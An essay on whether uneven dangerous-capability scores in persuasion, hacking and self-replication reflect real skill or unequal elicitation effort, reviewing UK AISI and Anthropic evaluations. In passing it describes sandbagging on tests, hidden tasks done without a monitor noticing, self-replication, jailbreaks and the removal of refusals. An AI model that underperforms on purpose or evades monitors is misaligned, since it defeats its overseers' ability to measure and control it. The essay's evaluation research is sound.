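# Unequal Elicitation as an Explanation for Uneven Dangerous-Capability Scores

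## The tests, the scores and what elicitation means

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm or help the model escape human control. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. The tests cover subjects including biology, AI research, persuasion, hacking and self-replication, which means a model setting up working copies of itself on other computers.

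One model can do very differently across those last three. It may change people's minds more effectively than human persuaders, solve a moderate share of hacking exercises, and mostly fail at the late stages of self-replication, where a copy has to start running on a new machine and stay there. This pattern is often called an uneven, or jagged, profile. The scores may differ because the model has a lot of one skill and little of another. But testers also put unequal work into the tests. They use different tools, amounts of computing and numbers of attempts, and sometimes give the model extra training in one domain and none in the next. Some of the unevenness could come from these differences, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how much.

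### What each family of tests measures

Persuasion tests need people, so they take the form of survey experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale, had them chat with a model under instructions to argue for a fixed position, and then asked again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The score is a subtraction:

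persuasive effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

Effects are measured in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that participants ended up, on average, 10 points further along the scale than they otherwise would have, not that one in ten switched sides.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had the control group chat with a model about a neutral subject, to exclude any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. They measured behaviour as well as opinions, using a donation task that is among the most harmless tests of persuasion. Participants talked with a model or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An effect of one percentage point on this task means that participants gave an average of one penny more.

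Hacking tests mostly run without human subjects. The basic test is the capture-the-flag task, which the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. In a beginner's version, the model might have to get past a faulty login page on a practice machine and submit the short password-like string behind it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts hacking tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need, from a technical non-expert up to a specialist with at least ten years in the field. The usual score is the share of tasks solved at each level, averaged over repeated attempts.

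A second unit is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Testers measure task length by estimating how long each task would take a human expert. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks hacking ability this way. At that rate, a one-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

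Cyber ranges are harder to pass than the separate exercises. A range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many successive steps, and one of UK AISI's ranges has nine flags along the route. The exercises test particular skills, while UK AISI describes the ranges as testing whether a model can keep planning and acting through a long attack. A model could have every skill the exercises test and still fail partway through a range, so a "hacking score" can measure either of two different abilities.

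Testers break self-replication into steps and build a simplified version of each. An early example, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, grouped acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new obstacles. RepliBench, UK AISI's current set, has 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. A typical early task is buying computing time from a cloud provider, which many office workers do every week. The score is the share of tasks solved. UK AISI warns that success on a simplified task does not guarantee success on the real one.

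There is no way to convert these units into one another. We can't say whether a ten-point shift in opinion is more or less than a one-hour time horizon, or than half the replication tasks, until someone picks a yardstick. The customary yardsticks differ by domain. Testers compare persuasion with human persuaders, hacking with years of professional experience, and replication with a list of tasks they wrote themselves. For safety, it is more useful to compare how close a model is, in each domain, to being able to do real damage. That requires a judgement about the world outside the test, which the raw scores don't provide.

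### The levers of elicitation

Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says the aim is to measure ability at the level the test's purpose calls for, which is not always the maximum. A tester needs extensive elicitation to learn what a determined criminal could get from a model, but not to learn what ordinary customers will get.

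The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's reported score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. Nobody observes the gap directly, because the tester did not get the better score. The closest check is whether the score has reached a plateau, where more budget or effort no longer raises it noticeably.

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that sets the task. A good prompt might tell the model to break the problem into parts or, in a persuasion test, to use facts and evidence. The next step is to give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Without them, a model can describe an attack but cannot carry one out. The scaffold is the program around the model that lets it use those tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sets a minimum in its elicitation guidelines: room to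 reason step by step, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way of handling tasks too long for the model to process at once.

The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, measured in word fragments called tokens. A model that runs out of tokens while on the right track scores zero, the same as a model that had no idea how to solve the task. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering.

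Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal. Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The higher number is meaningful only if someone could pick out the attempt that worked. A hacker can often see that a break-in succeeded, and some tests build this in as oracle feedback, showing the model during the test whether its submitted answer is correct. A persuader has no such signal, and can't rerun the same conversation on a person who has already had it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) instead used a reward model, trained to predict which reply will work best, to choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn.

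Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on examples of the task. Fine-tuning for elicitation is hard to separate from post-training, which is all the training after the first large run that shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and acts. Training a model to code well counts as post-training when a developer does it before release, and as elicitation when a tester does it afterwards to see what the model can do.

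The last elicitation method is removing refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test counts as a failure unless someone deals with it. METR treats ethical refusals as spurious failures, which are failed runs that seem easy to fix without making the model more capable, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is a worse problem because the model may show no sign of it.

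### Who can pull which lever

Most outside testers work through an API, an interface that sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Their access differs from that of the developer and of anyone who has the weights, whether from downloading an openly released model or stealing a closed one.

| Lever | Developer | Outside tester with API access | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
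| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes, often with better in-house versions | Yes, given time to build them | Yes, home-made or downloaded |
| Token budget and number of attempts | Yes | Up to the provider's limits and the tester's funds | Up to the limits of the hardware |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Only where the developer offers it | Yes |
| Removal of refusals | Yes | With a special version from the developer, or by tricking the model | Yes, cheaply |

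*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (sending queries and reading the outputs), grey-box (some view of the model's internals, plus fine-tuning on the tester's own data) and white-box (full access). External evaluators often get only black-box access. That is enough to test a version of the model without refusal training, but the developer has to agree to supply it. Even UK AISI, which gets access to some models before their public release, often has no access to fine-tuning.

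Testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In a week, a tester can run existing tests with basic prompts, but usually can't build a scaffold for the new model or find out why a run failed and repeat it.

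A published score therefore estimates what a particular tester could get out of a model under that tester's constraints. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors vary in their elicitation skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Some would do worse than the testers, but an attacker with the weights and no deadline might do much better. Official thinking tends to focus on the second possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that most AI risk evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose policy is to test with the best available scaffolds and almost no refusals, and still treat the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

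UK AISI wrote its protocol because, by its own account, elicitation had been part science and part craft. Methods were inconsistent and carried over badly from one model or task to another, so lessons did not accumulate. Under the protocol, researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot, keep tuning data separate from test data, and report what failed as well as what worked, so that other teams don't repeat failed methods. Separating the data matters because elicitation can also inflate a score. A scaffold tuned on the test questions will do better on them than on new ones.

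A shared checklist makes the work easier to reproduce and compare, but it does not make the effort equal. Two teams can complete the same checklist, and one can still stop well before its scores plateau. It is also unclear what equal effort would mean. The International Network advises testers to score every model's answers the same way but to choose how they obtain those answers according to their goal, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. Equal effort is even harder to define across domains, since persuasion tests, for example, have no obvious equivalent of a command line.

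### The separability argument

Separability is the claim that dangerous abilities are distinct skills that can arrive at different times. The argument for it starts from the fact that the tasks demand different things. Changing a stranger's mind takes one short conversation, breaking through a network takes a long run of correct steps, and keeping a copy of a model running on rented machines takes money, accounts and upkeep. There is no obvious reason for a model to become good at all of these at once, and if the scores stay uneven across generations of models, the simplest explanation is that the skills are distinct. Distinct skills will then reach dangerous levels at different times, which gives people warning. If persuasive models arrive first, society has time to prepare for models that can hack, and people can still switch off a model that can hack but cannot keep copies of itself running.

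The argument does not depend on the skills being unrelated. General improvement could raise every score together and still leave gaps of a year or two, which would be plenty of time to do something useful.

Current practice already relies on part of this argument. UK AISI tracks what it calls precursor capabilities, such as obtaining computing power independently, because a model would need them before it could actually replicate. The trade body techUK (2024) described the institute's evaluations as early warning signs rather than certifications of safety. Neither position requires accepting the whole argument, since an evaluator can watch for precursors without expecting them to appear one at a time.

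The argument requires that the gaps between domains remain when each domain is tested well. *Declare and Justify* (2024) counts adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind evaluation results and argues that many of those assumptions cannot yet be well justified.

The objection from unequal elicitation is that a low score may show only that nobody tried very hard in that domain, in which case the model could already have the ability, and the first person to try hard could bring it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the ability.

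## How unequal elicitation can create or hide differences between domains

Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of hacking exercises and 5% of a set of self-replication tasks. To work out how much of that difference is skill, it helps to write down what goes into a score. The simplest version has three terms:

log-odds of success = ability + elicitation gain − task difficulty

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 5% has log-odds of about −2.9. Log-odds are useful here because they can increase or decrease without limit, while success rates must stay between 0% and 100%.

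Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted almost exactly this equation to public results on coding tasks, with scaffold quality in place of the elicitation gain. They tried eight ways of combining model ability and scaffold quality, and none clearly beat adding the two, though several came close. The additive model also worked for pairings of model and scaffold that were not in the fitting data. Given one successful and one failed run on a standard coding benchmark, it rated the successful run as likelier to succeed 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task. Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. The result also may not carry over neatly from coding to other domains, but addition is still a reasonable starting point.

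Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's gives the gap:

gap = difference in ability + difference in elicitation gain − difference in task difficulty

A model may score lower on the replication tasks because it is less capable at them, because the tasks are harder, or because the testers elicited less of its ability. The scores would look the same in each case.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the paper sets one benchmark's difficulty to zero to fix the scale. A separate term for elicitation would add a second ambiguity, because moving any amount from ability to elicitation gain would also leave the predicted scores unchanged.

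Giving an old model and a new one the same hacking and replication tasks rules out task difficulty as the cause of any change in the gap between domains. The change could still come from either skill or elicitation, unless elicitation raised the old model's scores as much as the new one's in each domain.

The equation doesn't apply directly to persuasion, which is scored by how much opinions shift rather than by a success rate. But the score depends on the same factors, so a good prompt can make up for a less persuasive model, and a very persuasive model can score low if its audience is stubborn.

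### Why equal effort does not mean equal gain

If elicitation adds the same amount to both domains in log-odds, both scores rise but the gap in log-odds stays the same. A gain specific to one domain can create a gap or remove one. Suppose a model is equally good at hacking and replication, on tasks of equal difficulty. If the hacking team spends a month on its scaffold and the replication team uses a basic one, the model will look as if it can hack but can't replicate. If the model is actually better at replication, the same month of work on the hacking scaffold could bring the two scores level and hide the difference.

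Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make the same argument about ranking models. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that suits some models better can. Adding more tasks doesn't fix this, because the scaffold favors the same models on every task. In their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Likewise, a team that doubles its number of replication tasks but keeps a poor scaffold will get a more precise estimate, but the scaffold will still bias it.

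Putting equal effort into every domain can still produce very unequal gains. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, applied one protocol to several benchmarks. Inference budgets far above the usual ones added about 12 points on a set of expert-level questions and almost nothing on a medical benchmark. Gains can also vary within a domain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Extra tokens help when a model would otherwise run out before finishing, but do little when it lacks a fact or has already settled on a wrong answer.

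Gains from elicitation can be large compared with differences between models. UK AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques help about as much as using five to twenty times as much training compute.

### A worked example

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* offers an illustration: a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. In log-odds, that is a move from about −2.94 to −0.85, a shift of about 2.1. The odds of success go up roughly eightfold. The same shift looks very different from other starting points:

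| Score before | Score after a shift of 2.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 |
| 5% | 30% | 25 |
| 50% | 89% | 39 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Elicitation raised the log-odds by the same amount in the domains that started at 50% and 90%, but comparing point gains would make it seem four times as effective in the first. Point gaps between domains mislead in the same way. Domains at 5% and 50% start 45 points apart and end 59 apart, so the profile seems to have become more jagged. Domains at 50% and 90% start 40 points apart and end 10 apart, so the unevenness seems to have mostly gone away. The log-odds gaps don't change in either case.

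If hacking and replication both score 5% at 2 million tokens but only hacking gets the larger budget, their scores become 30% and 5%. A reader could easily conclude that the model had learned to hack before it learned to replicate.

The problem is worst when a model scores zero, which is also the result people find most reassuring in a dangerous domain. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task may have a true success rate of 0.1% or of 14%, since a model with a 14% rate would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty. The shift in the example would raise the first rate to just under 1% and the second to about 57%.

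Benchmark ceilings also hide differences. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an easy benchmark by current standards, although o3 is more capable. When a domain's scores are already near the maximum, a lot of extra elicitation can leave them almost unchanged.

Some distortion remains even when scores are converted to log-odds. The equation that Ho and colleagues use includes a slope for each benchmark, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. An improvement that raises a score from 50% to 89% on one benchmark would raise it from 50% to only 74% on a benchmark with half the slope. A hacking test whose tasks are similar in difficulty may therefore show a much larger gain than a replication test whose tasks vary widely, even if the model improved equally at both.

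### What each explanation predicts

Skill and elicitation can produce the same scores on one occasion, but they predict different results when testers change the conditions.

| What testers do | If the gap is mostly skill | If the gap is mostly elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise budgets in both domains until scores plateau | The gap remains | The gap shrinks or reverses |
| Run both sets of tasks with several scaffolds | The same domain leads each time | The lead depends on the scaffold |
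| Have other teams repeat the tests | Teams with different methods find similar gaps | The gap follows each team's effort |
| Put extra work into the weaker domain | Its score barely moves | Its score jumps |
| Retest an old model with new methods | The old gap reappears | The weaker domain catches up without new training |

Unequal elicitation could easily explain only part of a gap between domains, so that equalizing it would halve the gap but not close it. To measure the two parts separately, testers have to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this for models and scaffolds by crossing them on the same tasks. A test of separability would also need to vary domains and elicitation methods in this way.

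A gap that remains after all this is good evidence of a difference in skill, but not proof, because every team may be missing the same technique or working under the same limits on access. A plateau can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues note that a curve can flatten because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. In the cyber range they studied, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest probably because it had hit a floor and the newest after completing most of the attack.

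If a newer model gains more from a large budget than an older one, as UK AISI found on hacking tasks, the ability to use the budget is arguably part of the model's skill. In the equation, this gain counts as elicitation because the tester decides whether to supply the budget. That choice seems more useful to someone who wants to know what the model could do if other people used it.

### Why correlations between benchmarks cannot settle it

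Another approach is to ignore elicitation and check whether models that do well in one domain also do well in others. They generally do. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. These results may not be enough to show that there is one general ability or that separability is wrong.

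A correlation across models shows whether the models that score higher in one domain also tend to score higher in another. It doesn't show whether the two domains reach dangerous levels at different times, which is what separability is about. Hacking and replication scores could correlate perfectly even if replication reached a dangerous level two years after hacking in every model family.

Elicitation can also create correlations between domain scores. A model tested with good scaffolds and a generous budget will tend to score higher in every domain than one tested with a basic prompt. If testers elicit some models better than others, but treat each model the same way across domains, scores will rise and fall together even where the underlying skills don't. If elicitation instead varies across domains, and does so differently for each model, the correlations will come out too low.

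Psychologists have a standard design for this problem, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure every trait with every method. If different methods give similar results for the same trait, they are probably measuring that trait. If measures of different traits agree whenever they share a method, the method is contributing to the agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Among tests of bias, a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more than two gender tests from different benchmarks did. In a wider comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

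The problem is worse for dangerous-capability tests, because each domain mostly has its own method. If a model's persuasion and hacking scores differ, the skills may be separate, or the methods may just reward different things. Telling which explanation is right would take something like a hacking test in which the model talks a novice through a break-in, and a persuasion test in which it runs a long influence campaign with tools.

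Unequal elicitation could also explain some of the apparent specialisation among models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than a single capability number predicted. They call this weak evidence of specialisation, but much of their data came from outside sources that did not use the same scaffold for every model.

### Latent and accessible ability

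A defender of separability can accept all of this and still have a good reply, which is that the effort needed to elicit a capability is part of what makes the harm difficult to cause. If hacking takes one prompt to elicit and replication takes six months of scaffold-building, then almost everybody can get the model to hack but not to replicate. On this view the uneven profile is real, and testers who work hardest on the weakest domain are measuring a capability that few criminals will ever have.

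The reply is correct about accessible ability, which is what a particular actor can get from a model with the skill, money, time and access they have. Latent ability is what the model could do with the best possible elicitation. Philosophers and psychologists have made similar distinctions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a language model's failure always means it lacks the competence.

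A claim about accessible ability has to name the actor who can access it. A model's capability profile may be uneven for a teenager with a chat subscription but flat for an intelligence agency with stolen weights. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar point about budgets. Results at low budgets are informative about misuse by people with few resources, while results at high budgets are informative about what well-resourced actors could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the target of elicitation as the ability a motivated bad actor could probably reach. It also acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved in some way, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ties the resources for elicitation to those of the actors in each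 threat model. The reviewers wanted more detail on what those resources were.

Published scores rarely measure the ability accessible to the people who matter, because each test reflects the tester's limits, not theirs. In the worked example, the ability needs 25 times the usual budget, but that would put it out of reach for few people, since the average run at UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10.

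Other kinds of elicitation do take a lot of work, but often only for the first person. Once a skilled team has spent six months building a scaffold, others can download it in an afternoon. What people can do with a model can therefore jump with no change in the model itself, and the Google DeepMind paper warns that a new technique may reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. Such jumps matter because the argument for separability relies on the gap lasting long enough for people to prepare.

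A single improvement in elicitation could also raise scores in several domains at once. McFadyen and colleagues raised scores in hacking, mathematics and expert-level questions with simple methods that require no knowledge of the subject, such as larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work and repeated submissions. Suppose that replication is at 5%, hacking is at 15%, and both become dangerous at 25%. The shift from the worked example would take replication to 30% and hacking to about 59%. The two would still be just as far apart in log-odds, but both would pass the threshold at the same time. Domains pass it at different times only if progress comes in steps smaller than the gaps between them. The experiment's benchmarks did not cover persuasion or replication, so it is an open question whether any one method would raise both along with hacking.

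### When elicitation can bound risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as replacing the people a developer is worried about with testers who are at least as dangerous, then seeing how far the testers get on a task that resembles the real one. Whether this works depends mostly on labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read whatever it publishes, which keeps them competitive with terrorists who read the same things.

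The bound applies only while conditions stay fixed. A developer that keeps the weights secure on its own servers can rerun the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, and respond if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, the developer would have to anticipate every later improvement. Redwood Research doubts that anyone could build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

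Some risks don't involve a human adversary. A model that copied itself without instructions, for example, would use the tools and budget it had for its ordinary work. Redwood Research calls the relevant test generalization-bounding elicitation. It puts an upper bound on how dangerous a model could become if something in deployment brought out behaviour that the test didn't.

Testers can try to elicit a model's full capabilities by prompting a version trained to help with everything. This works if they have thought of the main reasons the model might underperform and the training has removed them. Training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up often, but it might not remove sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks.

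Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is stronger if the model also underperforms on the training examples and loses reward for it. It can still fail if there are too few examples, or if human demonstrations teach the model a worse strategy than its own. Models and humans can use different strategies. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

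These conditions are probably easier to meet in some domains than in others. A hacking exercise has an automatic check for success, which makes it a convenient source of training data. A persuasion test needs people, which makes it slow and expensive to run. A hacking score may therefore be close to an upper limit on what the model can do, while a persuasion score shows only what it has managed so far. The gap between the two scores is then weak evidence of a difference in skill.

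To show that a gap between two domains is real, testers need an upper limit on the model's ability only in the domain where it scored lower. Barring luck or cheating, the high score already shows that the model has at least that much ability, but the low score may reflect weak elicitation. Given a way to compare the two domains, the gap is real if a strong team with good access and plenty of time still can't raise the low score to the level of the high one. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on the lower-scoring domain.

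## What published evaluations disclose about how each domain was tested

Published evaluation reports are observational evidence about elicitation. If the testers describe the conditions in each domain, readers can check whether they were equal, but not how much any differences changed the scores, because nobody repeated the tests with the conditions swapped between domains.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect. If hacking gets the best scaffolds and the highest scores, the scaffolds may have raised the scores, or high scores from earlier models may have led testers to put more work into testing hacking.

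### One tester, three domains

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the best place to start because one organisation, UK AISI, tested hacking, self-replication and persuasion over the same two years. The newest models it covers date from October 2025, so its scores are well below what current models can do.

In late 2023, the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later they solved 50%, and one model had become the first to complete any expert-level tasks. For self-replication, the report gives results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In persuasion, larger models shifted opinions further, among both open and closed models.

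Models scored higher on replication than on hacking in these results, contrary to the view that replication lags behind. Within replication, the top models were good at getting money and computing power, but much worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. Hacking results were similarly uneven. In the nine-flag cyber range, models increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags, but success rates on the other two stayed low. Which domain looks weaker depends partly on how many late-stage tasks the average includes.

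With only 11 tasks, the replication average is also imprecise. UK AISI calculates its standard errors from the spread between tasks. If a model averages 60% by passing some tasks nearly every time and failing the rest nearly every time, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, more than the gap between 50% and 60%.

UK AISI plots the best score so far in each domain and doesn't name the models, so the hacking record and the replication record could belong to different models. A profile built from these charts describes the frontier as a whole and may not match any single model.

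The table sets out the test conditions in each domain. "Not disclosed" means that the report gives no details specific to that domain.

| Condition | Hacking | Self-replication | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | API, sometimes before release or with different safeguards | API, sometimes before release or with different safeguards | Open models that UK AISI could train, and closed models as their developers trained them |
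| Fine-tuning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, on open models |
| Scaffold work | Two weeks on one leading model; not disclosed for the headline scores | Not disclosed | A reward model to choose replies, in some conditions |
| Tools | Command line | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Token budget per attempt | 2.5 million in the scaffold experiment; not disclosed for the headline scores | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
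| Attempts | 10 per task | 10 per task | Average over participants |
| Unit | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Shift in opinion, in percentage points |

UK AISI used a different elicitation method in each domain. For persuasion, it fine-tuned open models and found that this training increased persuasiveness more than extra model size did, so small models could rival larger and more expensive ones. For hacking, it modified the scaffold. For replication, it discloses very little beyond the number of attempts.

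The replication team may still have done such work. UK AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so months of work on a scaffold could go unpublished. But readers of the report can't tell whether the low scores on late-stage replication tasks are near a plateau.

In an appendix, UK AISI warns that it "may be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities, particularly in adversarial scenarios". It often has no access to fine-tuning, uses less computing power during tests than it could, and only sometimes builds custom scaffolds. The warning covers every domain, but these limits probably don't affect every domain equally. A short conversation about politics doesn't need an elaborate scaffold or millions of tokens, while copying a model onto a rented machine might need both. The persuasion researchers worked around the lack of fine-tuning access by training open models.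 Someone could do the same for replication, but the report describes no attempt.

Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. In log-odds, the rise from 9% to 50% on the hacking tasks is a shift of 2.3, and the rise from 5% to 60% on the replication tasks is a shift of 3.3. The larger token budget in the worked example produced a shift of 2.1. Models clearly improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but if the newer models also had better scaffolds and bigger budgets, these caused some of the rise, and their share could differ between domains. The report does not state whether the testing conditions stayed the same.

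Persuasion is the exception. UK AISI gave the open models it tested identical post-training to isolate the effect of scale. It could not do this for closed models, which their developers had already trained in their own ways.

Refusals can also distort a profile, because developers defend some subjects much more heavily than others. UK AISI timed its experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find. If a tester left the safeguards on, the model would tend to look least capable in the best-defended domain.

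### What the developers disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, doesn't report separate hacking scores for Fable, the public version. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, but when its safeguards flag a request as risky hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The safeguards fired on all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable's hacking performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

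Because of a routing rule, an outside tester with only public access would score an old model on hacking and a new one on persuasion. The scores would make it seem that a single model had uneven capabilities. Anthropic avoids this problem in its own hacking tests by using Mythos with the safeguards off.

Its other tests used different versions of the model:

| Domain | Version tested | Setting | Anthropic's verdict |
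|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Final Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | Flaws in real software | In the lower of two risk tiers |
| Biology | Final Mythos 5.1 and an earlier version without refusal training | Automated tasks, and projects with human experts | Treated as past the lower of two thresholds |
| Influence campaigns | A version without refusal training | Simulated targets | Inconclusive |
| AI research | Final Mythos 5.1 | Past engineering problems, and everyday use by staff | Below the threshold |
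| Self-replication | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | None |

Of the three domains, hacking has the most detailed account of test conditions. On ExploitBench, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It can capture up to 16 flags per flaw, for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each flaw, with a limit of 300 turns per attempt. It then reran the whole benchmark, changing only the scaffold, which now prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early without full control. The average rose from 11.80 flags to 12.61.

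That is a modest gain, but it came from a simple change that testers could easily leave out. Stopping early may also have lowered Mythos 5.1's score on an internal test of diagnosing faults in Anthropic's systems, where it scored slightly below the less expensive Opus 5. Anthropic says this may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations on the same token budget, though it doubts that this affected the score much.

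Anthropic did not try to get the highest possible score on every test. It ran ExploitBench with the standard scaffold from the benchmark's creators instead of one built for Claude, which makes scores easier to compare but may lower them. It also describes no extra fine-tuning for hacking. On some tests, though, stronger elicitation could have raised the score only slightly. In one, the model was given crashes from an old version of Firefox and built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences.

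Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse or underperform on several biology tests, so Anthropic took some scores from an earlier version without refusal training. That version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that it had worse scientific judgement than the final model. If so, it would be a poor guide to what a criminal could get by jailbreaking the final model. Better scaffolds and prompts partly fixed the earlier version's mistakes, but did not supply the ideas and knowledge it lacked.

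These scores came from more than one version, which readers could easily miss. A summary near the start of the card states that Anthropic ran all its evaluations of catastrophic risks on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but the biology section two pages later describes the earlier version. If a developer's own summary can be wrong about this, it's risky to assume that results in the same table were obtained under equal conditions.

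Anthropic still tests something close to persuasion, but its test has little in common with UK AISI's survey experiments. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the version Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model gets a scaffold and simulated social media tools and must run an entire campaign against moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the campaign aims to stop people voting. Because it involves tools and long tasks, this kind of persuasion test could help show whether uneven scores across domains come from the model's skill or from the test method.

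Without refusal training, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nonetheless called the result inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated. A model that can persuade simulated users may not be able to change real people's minds. More elicitation wouldn't settle the question, since the score is already high. Anthropic would need to test with human participants, or at least use a harder simulation.

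There is no comparable test for self-replication. The card's autonomy section covers AI research and misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Other tests check whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, an ability that would help a model trying to copy itself but is not self-replication.

A missing score can reflect high ability. Anthropic stopped running its automated AI research tasks on new models because recent ones had beaten the best human results on many of them. It also says it may skip laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier. Both choices are sensible ways to limit testing work, but they make the amount of effort in a domain depend partly on what testers already believe about it.

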